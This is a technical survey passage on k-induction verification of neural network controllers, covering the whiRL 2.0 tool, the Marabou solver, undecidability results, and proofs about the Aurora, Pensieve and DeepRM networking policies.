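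Recurrent policies make this harder because they carry a memory, a list of numbers, from one step to the next, and the state must include it. Only some memory values can result from real histories. Marzari and colleagues note that standard methods have no test to tell these from impossible ones. They add that even with such a test, describing the unsafe values exactly would be intractable.

The inductive step can also fail because the user has deliberately simplified the system. whiRL 2.0, the tool by Amir and colleagues, lets the user drop input fields that seem irrelevant to a property. The simplified system has a transition whenever some values of the dropped fields allow it, and these values can change arbitrarily between transitions. In the earlier system, (x, y) moves to (y, ReLU(0.5x)). If we drop x, it can take any value, so the next y can be any non-negative number. The property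 y ≤ 1 is 2-inductive in the full system, but in the simplified one its inductive step fails for every k. whiRL 2.0 therefore goes back to the full query if the simplified one yields a spurious counterexample.

Some verification methods also approximate the network itself. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) describes a small recurrent network whose output is always 0. A fast method that tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each value gives upper bounds of 1, 2 and 3 for the output after one, two and three steps. It therefore cannot show that the output is at most 2 after three steps, whereas an exact solver can.

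If the model includes behavior that the real system cannot produce, k-induction may fail to prove a true property, but the extra behavior cannot lead to a proof of a false one. Adding constraints can remove this behavior, but a constraint that also excludes real behavior can lead to a proof of a false property.

### The undecidability theorem

Even with a perfect model and an exact solver, some failures are unavoidable. Hosseini and colleagues proved that verifying neural policies over unlimited time is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every system and property. Their theorem covers piecewise linear policies, with or without memory, in piecewise linear environments. The properties are written in linear temporal logic, which combines inequalities about the state with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The same problem is decidable for a fixed number of steps.

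The proof, in the full version of *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, uses an environment that copies the policy's last action into the next state, so the system amounts to a recurrent ReLU network running on its own output. Such networks can simulate any computer program. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) showed in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* that most questions about them are undecidable, including whether a particular output ever exceeds a given constant. The claim that it never does is a safety property, the kind k-induction is meant to prove.

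An earlier paper offered a proof for policies without memory. Hosseini and colleagues reject that proof because it builds a discontinuous function from finitely many ReLUs, which can only produce continuous functions. Their own argument extends to policies without memory if the environment stores the memory instead. The policy outputs the memory's contents as part of its action and receives them back as part of the next state.

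The theorem implies that some true safety properties are not k-inductive for any k. Each base case and inductive step covers a fixed number of steps, so an exact solver can decide it given enough time. If every true safety property were k-inductive for some k, we could try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inductive step succeeded or we found a violation in the base case. This procedure would decide an undecidable problem.

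The same reasoning applies to strengthening. A program could list all formulas made of linear inequalities with rational coefficients and test whether each one is an inductive strengthening of the property. If every true property had such a strengthening, this search would again decide an undecidable problem, so some true properties have none.

The theorem still allows proofs for particular policies. Hosseini and colleagues themselves proved that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart forever, in a piecewise linear approximation of the physics. Their search for inductive invariants took less than 12 seconds for each of four limits on the pole's angle. For a policy with one layer of 32 neurons, the search timed out after 10,000 seconds for two of the limits, although it had proved a stricter limit for the same policy in 41 seconds.

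### Telling spurious counterexamples from real ones

When the inductive step is SAT, the solver returns a concrete sequence $s_0, \dots, s_k$. If some run reaches $s_0$, that run followed by the rest of the sequence is a real violation of the property in the model. We can look for such a run with bounded model checking by replacing "reaches a bad state" with "reaches $s_0$" in the query. A run that reaches any later state in the sequence would also give a violation.

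Gadelha and colleagues built this check into their verifier for C programs. The base case searches forwards from the initial states, the inductive step produces a sequence that ends in an error, and the tool reports a bug when the two meet. In the best case, this halves the number of rounds needed to find a bug. On 5,591 programs, however, this method found slightly fewer real bugs than plain k-induction and raised more false alarms. The team traced the false alarms to wrong invariants and to incomplete counterexamples for programs with arrays.

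If the search finds no path to $s_0$, the property may still be false, because the path may be longer than the search covers. Even if no run reaches $s_0$, a run may violate the property through a different sequence of states. Suppose the household in the tank example never draws any water, so the late-stopping policy takes the level through the whole numbers to 21. For the inductive step, the solver may return a move from 19.5 to 20.5 as a counterexample. No run reaches 19.5, so this counterexample is spurious, even though the property is false. With real-valued states, the solver picks one point out of infinitely many, so a search for that exact point can easily miss a violation close by.

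Some methods can fail without producing a sequence. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) describes a method that splits the check of a candidate invariant into one query about the network and one about the environment, linked by an intermediate condition. A query may fail only because that condition was poorly chosen, so the method also searches separately for states that satisfy the candidate but whose successors do not. Finding such states proves that the candidate is not inductive, but the safety property it was meant to prove may still be true.

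A real counterexample does not necessarily show that a policy is dangerous, because the property may be stricter than the task requires. For example, the docking spacecraft in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) makes detours that violate such a property but do not make the policy dangerous.

To be certain that a counterexample is spurious, we would have to prove that no run of any length reaches $s_0$. This is itself an unbounded safety property, which can be as hard to prove as the original. De Moura and colleagues therefore assume that states like $s_0$ are unreachable, add this assumption to the property and test whether k-induction can prove the strengthened property.

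## How whiRL 2.0 encodes and runs the queries

whiRL 2.0 is a Python program that turns a description of a policy and its environment into queries for Marabou and uses each answer to choose the next query. Amir and colleagues kept whiRL 1.0's code for loading networks and for bounded model checking. They added a module that generates induction queries, one that lets the user drop input fields, and one that searches for invariants. The code and the original experiments have been public since May 2021 as *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021).

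### From the user's description to a query

The user describes the system the same way as for whiRL 1.0 and marks the bad or good states with a predicate, a test that each state passes or fails.

In their conference slides, Amir and colleagues define a state as the network's input together with its output, so the predicate can refer to both the situation and the action. Most requirements on a controller depend on both. For example, a state is bad if packet loss is high and the controller decides to keep sending at the same rate, but high packet loss alone does not make it bad.

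Take the requirement that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under persistent high packet loss with low delay. Let K be the set of observations that fit this description. In the definition by Eliyahu and colleagues, each consists of three numbers:

- the trend in delay, between −0.01 and 0.01;
- the ratio of the average delay to the lowest delay so far, between 1 and 1.01;
- the sending ratio, which compares packets sent with packets arriving, at least 2.

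whiRL 2.0 makes k copies of the network, one for each state in the sequence. It requires every observation to lie in K and every output to be zero or higher, which means that the policy does not lower the rate. For k = 5, the induction query amounts to

$$\exists\, o_1,\dots,o_{14}\in K.\;\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{5} N(o_i,\dots,o_{i+9})\ge 0.$$

The first copy receives observations 1 to 10, the second receives 2 to 11, and the fifth receives 5 to 14. This is the sliding window, and the tool enforces it with equations between the inputs of neighboring copies. (Amir and colleagues write that consecutive inputs share k − 1 observations, but k must mean the length of the window there. For Aurora, they share nine at every step.)

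Raising k would achieve nothing without these equations, though Amir and colleagues describe them as a way to cut down the search. The solver could use the same state, one in which the policy fails to lower the rate, in all five copies. With the equations, each observation must move one place from one copy to the next. Suppose the policy fails to lower the rate only when the third-oldest observation shows a burst of extra loss and the fourth-oldest does not. One step later, the fourth-oldest has become the third-oldest, so the policy lowers the rate. The query is then SAT at k = 1 and UNSAT at k = 2.

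Eliyahu and colleagues also mention that the action in one state determines the sending rate recorded in the newest entry of the next. But Aurora's three statistics do not include the sending rate, and the published definitions of the properties restrict each new observation only to its range. Under these definitions, the network traffic may respond in the same way to a higher and a lower rate. This makes the model very permissive, so a proof is harder to get but covers more environments.

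### The size of an Aurora query

One copy of Aurora's network has 30 inputs and 48 ReLUs, so five unconnected copies would have 150 inputs. Each of the four transitions equates 27 inputs of one copy with 27 inputs of the next. This removes 108 inputs and leaves 42, three for each of the 14 observations in the formula. In general, k connected copies have 27 + 3k distinct inputs and 48k ReLUs.

| k | Inputs of k unconnected copies | Distinct inputs with the sliding window | ReLUs | Possible on/off patterns |
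|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 48 | $2^{48}$ |
| 2 | 60 | 33 | 96 | $2^{96}$ |
| 5 | 150 | 42 | 240 | $2^{240}$ |
| 10 | 300 | 57 | 480 | $2^{480}$ |

Each extra step therefore adds only three new inputs but another 48 ReLUs, which make the problem hard.

The sliding window makes many of the patterns in the last column impossible. In a network with two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer corresponds to a straight line that separates the inputs for which it is on from those for which it is off. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight patterns of three neurons cannot occur. Aurora has only one hidden layer, so the same reasoning applies to all 240 neurons at k = 5, which divide a 42-dimensional space into at most about $2^{157}$ regions. That is a tiny fraction of $2^{240}$ but still far too many to check one by one.

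Some properties reduce the number of free inputs. Under excellent conditions, the sending ratio is exactly 1 in every observation, so 14 of the 42 inputs at k = 5 are constants. The preprocessor that Wu and colleagues describe for Marabou 2.0 removes constants and merges variables it finds to be equal, so the duplicated inputs add little work for the solver.

### Bound tightening

Marabou avoids most of the patterns by computing a lower and an upper bound for each neuron's weighted sum. If the lower bound is at least zero, the neuron outputs the sum unchanged for every input that the query allows. If the upper bound is at most zero, the neuron always outputs zero. In both cases, the solver can replace the ReLU with a linear equation instead of splitting on it.

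The early-stopping policy for the water tank, N(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − 19)), is small enough to follow by hand. In the inductive step with k = 1, the level x lies between 0 and 20. The inner sum x − 19 lies between −19 and 1, so the inner neuron can be on or off. Its output is between 0 and 1, so the outer sum is too. The outer neuron is therefore on in both cases, which leaves two cases instead of four.

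The policy adds at most one litre, so the bounds alone show only that the next level is at most 21. To finish the proof, the solver has to split on the inner neuron, which gives the same two cases as the earlier proof by hand, x up to 19 and x from 19 to 20. Neither case allows a level above 20, so the answer is UNSAT.

The bounded query with k = 21 needs no split, although it contains 20 transitions. The tank starts empty, so after i steps the level is at most i, and the inner neuron outputs zero in all 20 copies that determine the transitions. An inductive step has no such starting point from which to compute bounds, which is one reason it can be much harder than a bounded query of the same length.

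For Aurora, the effect depends on the property. Under excellent conditions, the inputs can hardly vary. If none of a neuron's weights exceeds 1 in absolute value, each observation can change the neuron's sum by at most 0.02 through the trend in delay and 0.01 through the delay ratio, so ten observations can change it by at most 0.3. If the sum exceeds 0.3 for one allowed input, the neuron is on for all of them. Under high packet loss, however, the published definition sets no upper limit on the sending ratio. If a neuron gives one sending ratio a positive weight and another a negative weight, its sum can take any value, so the input ranges don't determine whether it is on. This may partly explain why the proof for high packet loss took hours and the one for excellent conditions took seconds, although the proof for high packet loss also needed a larger k.

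After each split, the solver recomputes the bounds. Fixing one neuron often decides others, but this isn't guaranteed. If tightening the bounds decides 216 of the 240 neurons, the remaining 24 have about 17 million patterns, which a computer can work through. If it decides only half, the remaining 120 have more than $10^{36}$. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues still describe the worst-case running time of exact solvers as exponential in the number of undecided neurons.

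### The alternating search

whiRL 2.0 does not know in advance whether a property is true, so it looks for a violation and a proof in turn. It starts at k = 1 and repeats three steps:

1. It runs the bounded query for k. If the answer is SAT, the property is false and the search ends.
2. It runs the induction query for k. If the answer is UNSAT, the property is true and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, it increases k by one and starts again, unless the time limit has passed.

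For a safety property, the two queries are the base case and the inductive step. For a liveness property, they are the loop search and the query for k consecutive states, none of which is good.

This procedure would need 43 queries on the tank's late-stopping policy. The bounded query first finds the overflow at k = 22. For every smaller k, the induction query is SAT because the solver can start at a level of 21 − k and let the policy add one litre per step. For the earlier system in which (x, y) moves to (y, ReLU(0.5x)), four queries are enough to prove y ≤ 1.

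Starting small makes sense because the early queries are usually quick to solve and any of them may settle the question. But successive queries overlap heavily, and verifiers normally start each one from scratch, as Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. They extended Marabou to record conflicts, combinations of on/off settings that cannot occur in any solution, and reuse them in later queries. This made three kinds of repeated task up to 1.9 times faster.

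None of the three tasks was k-induction, and the proof by Elsaleh and colleagues assumes that the network stays the same, whereas k-induction adds a copy of the network in every round. But the idea should carry over to the liveness query. Any k + 1 consecutive states with no good state contain two shorter sequences of the same kind, the first k states and the last k. A combination that is impossible in the query for k is therefore impossible in copies 1 to k of the next query and in copies 2 to k + 1, so the solver could use each conflict twice.

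### Input abstraction

Users can abstract a query by dropping input fields that seem irrelevant to the property, and whiRL 2.0 then leaves those fields' values free. An UNSAT answer to the induction query proves that the liveness property holds whatever the dropped fields contain, which is stronger than the original property. Amir and colleagues give the example of an Aurora property that holds even without the five oldest observations. They would conclude that the policy essentially depends only on the five latest, though strictly this follows only for that property. They did not use abstraction on Aurora, but they did on DeepRM, where they freed the inputs for processor and memory use. The result therefore covers every level of use instead of only an idle or fully occupied cluster.

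A SAT answer may be spurious because the solver can assign contradictory values to a dropped field. In the Aurora example, the sixth-latest observation in the first copy is the seventh-latest in the second. If the user has dropped both fields, the solver can assign heavy loss in one copy and light loss in the other, even though both observations describe the same moment. After a SAT answer, whiRL 2.0 runs the full query, so a failed attempt at abstraction only adds running time.

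Abstraction does not necessarily make a query easier, because the network keeps all its ReLUs and the query can have more independent inputs. At k = 5, giving each copy its own values for the five oldest observations raises the number of independent inputs from 42 to 102. Amir and colleagues present abstraction mainly as a way to see what a policy's decisions depend on.

### When every state is initial

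Because every state in the Aurora model is an initial state, safety properties do not need induction. Any bad state is already a run of length one, so whiRL 2.0 can check each property with a single copy of the neural network, as it does for DeepRM's requirements. Every counterexample is a run of the model, even if real network traffic might never produce the history it contains.

This choice would not work for the tank. If every state is initial and the model includes a level of 25 litres, the tank can start at 25 litres, and the property is false under any policy. The choice works for Aurora because a state is bad only if the policy responds wrongly to it, and a policy can in principle respond correctly to every state.

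A SAT answer to the induction query is not enough to refute a liveness property, even though every Aurora sequence starts in an initial state. If the policy fails to lower the rate in five states and lowers it in the sixth, it has still lowered the rate eventually. The sequence is a violation only if it can continue forever without reaching a good state.

A cycle is the simplest way for this to happen. With a sliding window, a run can cycle every p steps only if its observations also repeat every p steps. In a two-step cycle, as Eliyahu and colleagues explain, the windows alternate between x, y, x, y, … and y, x, y, x, …. A search for a p-step cycle therefore has only 3p independent inputs, or 12 for a four-step cycle, compared with 42 for the induction query at k = 5. In the simplest cycle, all ten observations are identical and stay that way, so checking for it takes only one copy of the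 network with three independent inputs.

The bounded search misses violations that never repeat a state, so in general the alternating search may never end. For excellent conditions, we can say more if the environment may respond to any action with any observation in the permitted ranges. These ranges are bounded and include their end points, and a state is not good if the output is at most zero, so the boundary is included here too. By a standard compactness argument, if there are sequences of every length without a good state, there is also an infinite one. So if the property is true, the induction query must become UNSAT at some k. With unlimited time, the search could go on forever only if the property is false and no cycle refutes it.

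The argument does not cover high packet loss, because the sending ratio has no upper limit in that case. The induction query failed on the earlier countdown from x to ReLU(x − 1) for the same reason.

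## Results on trained networking controllers

Amir and colleagues tested whiRL 2.0 on Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM, the three controllers from the whiRL 1.0 study. Apart from small changes that Marabou required, these policies were not trained with verification in mind, so the tests show what the tool can do with ordinarily trained policies. All tests ran on a six-core desktop computer with 32 GB of memory.

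| Controller | What the team proved | k | Decisions in the query | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | If conditions stay excellent, the rate eventually rises | 2 | 2 | Seconds |
| Aurora | Under persistent high packet loss with low delay, the rate eventually falls | 5 | 5 | About 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | After slow downloads, the policy does not pick the highest resolution | 1 | 1 | About 20 minutes |
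| DeepRM | If all queued jobs are identical, scheduling job 2 outranks waiting | Not used | 1 | Seconds |

Only the two Aurora proofs involve more than one decision.

### Aurora

Both Aurora properties are liveness properties, so each proof consists of a single UNSAT answer. In every state of the query, all ten observations must lie in these ranges:

| | Excellent conditions | Poor conditions |
|---|---|---|
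| Trend in delay | −ε to ε | −ε to ε |
| Average delay divided by lowest delay so far | 1 to 1 + ε | 1 to 1 + ε |
| Sending ratio | Exactly 1 | At least 2 |
| Output in a good state | Positive (rate rises) | Negative (rate falls) |

Eliyahu and colleagues, who first formulated the properties, set ε to 0.01 and called such constants "fairly ad hoc".

Amir and colleagues describe poor conditions as high delay and high packet loss, but the ranges in their appendix require a delay close to its minimum. High loss with low delay occurs on links with small buffers, where routers drop surplus packets instead of queueing them. With large buffers, congestion first increases delay, and the proof does not cover that case. The loss must also be severe, because a sending ratio of 2 means only half of the traffic arrives. A link that loses every fifth packet has a ratio of 1.25 and falls outside the range.

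whiRL 2.0 proved the property for excellent conditions with k = 2, so the policy never makes two decisions in a row without raising the rate while these conditions last. The one-step version, which requires that the policy never lowers its rate under excellent conditions, is false. (Amir and colleagues also computed a limit on how large the decrease can be.)

If both results are correct, the policy can fail to raise its rate only when the observations fluctuate within their narrow ranges, and it then raises the rate at the next decision. If all ten observations in the window were identical and the next one were the same, neither the window nor the output would change. A policy that failed to raise its rate would therefore fail twice in a row, which the proof excludes.

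However, the proof conflicts with the earlier paper, and neither team explains the discrepancy. Eliyahu and colleagues reported a loop in which the policy keeps lowering its rate under excellent conditions. Two consecutive states from that loop would satisfy the induction query for k = 2, so the query cannot be UNSAT for the same network and ranges.

The two teams may have used different networks, since every training run produces different weights. They may also have meant different properties. Amir and colleagues write that whiRL 1.0 had failed to verify two liveness properties of Aurora. In the earlier paper, the two properties without a counterexample were that the rate eventually *changes* under excellent conditions and that it eventually falls under heavy loss. If the new proof is about change, it is much weaker than a proof of increase, because a policy that lowers its rate forever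 would also pass. This is only a guess, and the appendix does require a positive output. Their conference slides also list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" as separate properties. The result is weak evidence until someone reruns the query with the published whiRL 2.0 code, which would take only seconds and probably settle the matter.

The proof for high packet loss does not have this problem. It is consistent with the earlier bounded search, which found no loop before timing out at k = 9, and it covers runs of any length.

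The one-step version is false here too. Eliyahu and colleagues found a counterexample in which the policy keeps its rate unchanged despite high and fluctuating loss. If whiRL 2.0 raised k one step at a time, as its search procedure prescribes, the induction query was still SAT at k = 4. The model would then contain a run in which the policy fails four times in a row to lower its rate, and the proof rules out a fifth consecutive failure.

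A faster solver might shorten the 4.5 hours considerably, but for years differences between tools made this awkward to test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition's standard format could not express several applications of the same network until a new version came out in 2026. To write a query over five decisions in the old format, users first had to merge five copies of the network into one.

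### Conditions that stay fixed whatever the policy does

In both Aurora proofs, the solver can choose any observations within the ranges, regardless of the policy's actions. Under excellent conditions, the modelled sender could therefore raise its rate a thousandfold without losing a packet, which does not happen on any real link.

The assumption is more reasonable than it looks, because the query contains only states in which the policy has responded wrongly, and the wrong response helps to keep conditions as they are. Under excellent conditions, the policy has kept or lowered its rate in all k states. A rate that caused no congestion before is unlikely to cause any now, unless other traffic arrives. Under heavy loss, the policy has kept or raised its rate, so the loss will probably continue.

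Learned controllers do get stuck in this way. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of Orca, a policy that adjusts the window computed by TCP Cubic, a conventional congestion control algorithm. The window limits how much data can be in transit, and Orca multiplies it by a factor between ¼ and 4. In one test, delay was low and TCP Cubic computed a window of more than 100, but Orca kept cutting it to less than 50, and the sending rate stayed low for a long time.

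To prevent such failures, Yang and colleagues train controllers with certificates that limit a single action for a given range of past observations. A certificate that the policy always enlarges the window when delay is low would rule out the trap. But a policy that occasionally fails to enlarge the window cannot get this certificate, even if it always corrects the mistake at the next step. A k-induction proof of liveness can still succeed for such a policy because it allows up to k − 1 wrong decisions in a row.

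Fixing the conditions limits how often the proof applies. The result for heavy loss requires 14 consecutive observations within the ranges. An observation outside the ranges stays in Aurora's window for ten decisions, and the proof does not cover the policy's behavior during that time. Under excellent conditions, the sending ratio must be exactly 1, so a single lost packet can put an observation outside the ranges.

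The proof also does not show that the rate falls overall. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, give Aurora's rule for updating the rate x after an output a:

$$x_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}x\,(1+\alpha a) & \text{if } a\ge 0,\\[2pt] x/(1-\alpha a) & \text{if } a<0,\end{cases}$$

where α is a constant that sets how strongly the policy can change the rate. Suppose α is 0.1 and the policy repeats the outputs 1, 1, 1, 1, −0.1. It lowers the rate once in every five decisions, so it satisfies the property. But the rate grows by a factor of 1.1⁴/1.01, or about 45%, in each round. Aurora may never do this under heavy loss, but the proof does not exclude it. To exclude it, one would have to bound the total change over several decisions, which is a different property.

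### Pensieve

Amir and colleagues wanted to prove that Pensieve lowers the resolution when downloads are slow and the buffer of downloaded video is nearly empty. They report a proof with k = 1. Their appendix sets the policy's 25 inputs as follows:

- the previous segment had the second-lowest resolution;
- the buffer contains four seconds of video, or one segment;
- the last eight downloads all took the same time d;
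- the eight throughput values follow from the resolution and d;
- the six available resolutions are constants;
- the number of segments still to play can take any value in its range.

The team varied d from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, which gives 111 values. For each value of d, the number of remaining segments is the only input that can vary. If each value had its own query, the average query took about 11 seconds.

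The proof does not cover histories in which download times vary, as real ones do, such as 5 seconds for one segment and 12 for the next. If the eight times could vary independently in steps of 0.1 seconds, there would be about 2 × 10¹⁶ histories, of which the team checked 111. The proof also omits times between these steps, such as 4.05 seconds. The policy probably behaves the same way at those times, but proving this would require a limit on how quickly the network's outputs can change.

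These restrictions are partly due to the solver, Marabou, which handles only linear and piecewise linear constraints. It cannot divide by a variable download time to compute the throughput, but fixing the download time makes the relation linear. Eliyahu and colleagues had fixed one of the two quantities for the same reason, and they recommend that designers avoid inputs that depend on each other in this way.

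The output condition in the appendix is also weaker than the informal property, because it requires only that some other resolution score higher than the highest one. The policy could therefore respond to a slow connection by moving from the second-lowest resolution to the second-highest, and the proved condition would still hold. With Pensieve's usual settings, that is a change from 750 to 2,850 kilobits per second, almost four times as much data. The bounded check in whiRL 1.0 used a stricter condition, that the policy does not stay above the lowest resolution. But its runs began at the start of a video, with only one segment downloaded, so neither result implies the other.

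Despite the label, the proof with k = 1 does not seem to use induction, which would need a transition between two states. The appendix describes a single state and a single decision. The solver checks whether any state in the described set is bad and finds none.

Amir and colleagues conclude that the bad states are unreachable, but this follows only for bad states in that set. A run may leave the set after one decision, because the next state records the resolution the policy just picked. If the policy picks any resolution other than the second-lowest, the proof does not cover its next decision.

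### DeepRM

DeepRM manages a cluster with ten processors and ten units of memory. At each step, it either schedules one of up to five queued jobs or waits. A small job needs one processor and one unit of memory for one time step, while a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 steps.

Amir and colleagues checked DeepRM without k-induction. They abstracted the current use of processors and memory, filled the queue with five identical jobs, either all small or all large, and searched for a state in which waiting scores at least as high as scheduling job 2. The solver returned UNSAT within seconds, so scheduling job 2 always scores higher than waiting when the queue holds either set of jobs, at any step of any run.

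An operator wants DeepRM to schedule a job when the cluster is empty and the jobs are small, but to wait when the cluster is full. whiRL 1.0 had already found individual cases in which DeepRM tried to schedule a job without free resources. The new proof shows that this happens whenever the cluster is full and the queue contains five identical jobs of either size. Amir and colleagues attribute this behavior to a bias towards job 2 that the policy acquired in training. The proof does not mean that the policy always schedules job 2, because another job may score higher still. It also does not cover queues with a mixture of jobs, which are presumably more common.

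### Properties over wider input ranges

Zangooei and colleagues criticise earlier verification of networking controllers for relying on what they call point properties, in which the user fixes both the input and the expected action. Each check covers very little, and the user has to know in advance which inputs matter. This criticism fits the Pensieve proof well. It is less fair to the proof about Aurora under heavy loss, in which all 42 inputs can vary, although 28 of them only slightly, and it does not fit the DeepRM proof, which allows any level of use.

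Their own tool, diffRL, compares the policy's action for an input x with its action for a slightly different input x + s. A property has the form

$$f\bigl(\pi(x),\,\pi(x+s)\bigr)\le d \quad\text{for all } x\in X \text{ and all permitted } s,$$

where π is the policy, X is a wide range of inputs, f measures the difference between the two actions and d is the largest acceptable difference. A robustness property lets every input change by a small amount ε and limits how far the action may move in either direction. A monotonicity property changes only some inputs, in one direction. If the measured throughput rises, for example, Pensieve should not switch to a much lower resolution.

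diffRL makes two copies of the network, as whiRL 2.0 does for k = 2, but no transition connects them. The copies receive two versions of the same moment, so the property still concerns a single decision. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that such a proof nevertheless covers every run that leads to an input in X, which is correct for requirements on single decisions.

The method cannot prove liveness properties, which state that the policy eventually does something. Zangooei and colleagues note that a network with a constant output would satisfy their properties. A version of Aurora that never changed its sending rate would pass every robustness and monotonicity test but fail both liveness properties.

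For Pensieve, the team set ε to 0.01 and counted a change of three or more resolution levels as a violation. They gave two solvers ten minutes per query. The solvers settled most queries when each input could vary over 60% or 80% of its range, but many timed out at 100%. Some violations remained at the end of training, including cases where higher measured throughput led to a much lower resolution. A network with about 27,000 parameters earned almost the same reward as one with 103,000 and left about 45% fewer queries undecided, which is a good reason to keep a policy small if it will be verified.

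Their version of Aurora takes only three past observations (nine numbers) as input, but its hidden layers are larger than those of the version with 48 neurons. They checked whether a small change in the observations can turn a clear increase of the sending rate into a clear decrease and, for robustness, also the reverse. At 70% of each input's range, all three solvers proved that it cannot. At 100%, Marabou and α,β-CROWN timed out, while the optimisation program Gurobi found counterexamples to all three properties.

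With nine inputs, the proofs at 70% of each input's range cover only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of all input combinations. For Pensieve, Zangooei and colleagues cut equal parts from both ends of each range. If they did the same for Aurora, the remaining region contains no states in which delay is close to its minimum. Both liveness proofs by Amir and colleagues are about such states, so the two sets of results would not overlap.

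Zangooei and colleagues also point out that Aurora's output is the mean of a normal distribution (with a standard deviation of 0.5 in their version), from which the controller draws its action. Both Eliyahu and colleagues and Amir and colleagues treat the output itself as the action, which is accurate only if the operator switches off the random draw after training. Otherwise, a positive output only makes an increase more likely than a decrease, and the policy can go k or more steps in a row without raising its rate.

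Each of these proofs applies to only one set of weights. Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora during seven episodes of training. Two properties passed the bounded checks both after the first episode and in the final network, and the other two failed throughout. They suspect that the reward penalises some mistakes so heavily that the policy learns to avoid them early. Zangooei and colleagues found less stable results for Pensieve, where some queries that a solver had proved safe at one stage of training had counterexamples at a later one. An operator who continues to train a verified policy therefore has to run the queries again, which for Aurora under heavy loss could take another 4.5 hours after each update.

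## Finding a stronger invariant

If the inductive step fails on a true property, we can either raise k or strengthen the property. Raising k requires no ingenuity, but it does not always work. With a good strengthening, the inductive step may need only one copy of the network, as it did with x ≤ 0 for the system in which x moves to ReLU(2x). Finding a good strengthening is hard, and because the problem is undecidable, no search can always succeed. The available methods differ mainly in who or what proposes the set of states and in whether they check that no transition leaves it.

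### Binary search in whiRL 2.0

whiRL 2.0 looks for invariants by moving a single number until the solver's answer changes. Amir and colleagues observed that many queries about networking controllers are SAT when the inputs can vary widely and UNSAT once the ranges are narrow enough. The user chooses which bound to move, on an input or on the output, and the tool finds the tipping point by binary search.

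They first applied this to Aurora's occasional mistake of lowering its rate under excellent conditions, to find out how large such a cut can be. The user sets the width ε of the input ranges and a precision η. The tool keeps track of two output values, one that it treats as impossible (initially −M for some large M) and one that it treats as possible (initially 0). It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the midpoint m of the two values.
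2. Search for a state with excellent conditions in which the output is m or lower.
3. If the answer is SAT, m becomes the new possible value. If it is UNSAT, m becomes the new impossible value.
4. Stop when the two values are less than η apart, and return the impossible one.

Suppose the lowest output under excellent conditions is −2.7, M is 16 and η is 1. The search tests the midpoints −8 (UNSAT), −4 (UNSAT), −2 (SAT), −3 (UNSAT) and −2.5 (SAT), then returns −3. So the policy never outputs −3 or less under these conditions. With α = 0.1 in Aurora's update rule, a single decision cuts the sending rate by less than 23%.

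Each query contains one copy of the network, and the whole search took a few seconds. Amir and colleagues do not state the bound they found. They write that the algorithm is correct because the solver is, but the printed version never checks −M. If the policy in the example could output −20, every query would be SAT and the search would wrongly return −16. One extra query at −M would fix this.

The other search concerns packet loss with low delay. The user sets an upper limit P on the sending ratio, and the tool looks for a lower limit L such that the policy always cuts its rate when all ten ratios lie between L and P. Binary search works because raising L only removes inputs, so an UNSAT answer stays UNSAT. This search also took seconds, compared with about 4.5 hours for the liveness proof under heavy loss. Where it applies, its result is stronger because the policy cuts its rate immediately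 rather than within five decisions.

Amir and colleagues also trained several versions of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards. The limits followed different patterns across versions. In some, the policy failed to cut its rate only if the highest of the ten ratios was at least twice the lowest. In others, only the ratios' absolute values mattered. The paper says these versions always cut the rate when all ratios lie between 1 and some value. Taken literally, this includes ten ratios of exactly 1, so the policy would slow down even under excellent conditions. The range is probably a slip, but the broader finding is plausible: policies with similar rewards can behave very differently on inputs unlike their training data.

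### Why a bound on one decision is not enough

Amir and colleagues define an invariant as a division of all states into two sets, with no transition from the first to the second. If the first set contains all initial states and the second contains all bad states, the first is an inductive invariant in the usual sense. But neither of their searches examines a transition, because each query contains one state and one decision.

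Both water tank policies add at most one litre per step at every level, and a binary search would find this bound for both. But the early-stopping policy keeps the level at or below 20 litres, while the late-stopping policy lets it rise further. The bound alone is therefore not enough to prove that a policy keeps the level within 20 litres.

Aurora's bounds have the same limitation. The set of states in which all ten sending ratios lie between L and P is not closed under transitions, because the next observation may fall outside that range. Every Aurora state is also initial, so the only inductive invariant is the set of all states. A bound that holds in every state is therefore an invariant, but adding it to a property does not exclude any states.

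In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Yuhao Zhou and Stavros Tripakis similarly write that whiRL 2.0 checks a weaker condition than inductiveness, and that special traits of networking systems make this possible.

To prove that a set is closed, the query must include the transition. For the tank, it would search for a level of at most c that leads to a level above c. Binary search is less reliable for such queries, because changing c changes both the states a transition may start from and the states it must reach. Take the system in which (x, y) moves to (y, ReLU(0.5x)), and the candidate "y ≤ 1 and x ≤ c", which is closed only if c is between 1 and 2. A binary search between 0 and 10 starts at c = 5 and gets SAT. That result alone does not show whether c is too high or too low, but the counterexample does. At c = 5, the next y can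 exceed 1, so c must decrease, whereas at c = 0.5, the next x can exceed c, so c must increase.

### Splitting the step into a network part and an environment part

Zhou and Tripakis leave it to the user to propose a set J of states and then check automatically that no transition leaves it. Checking this in one query is slow, because the solver has to deal with the network and the environment together. They therefore introduce an intermediate condition, the bridge, and check two statements:

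$$J(s)\wedge a=N(s)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{Bridge}(s,a),\qquad \mathrm{Bridge}(s,a)\wedge \mathrm{Env}(s,a,s')\;\Rightarrow\;J(s').$$

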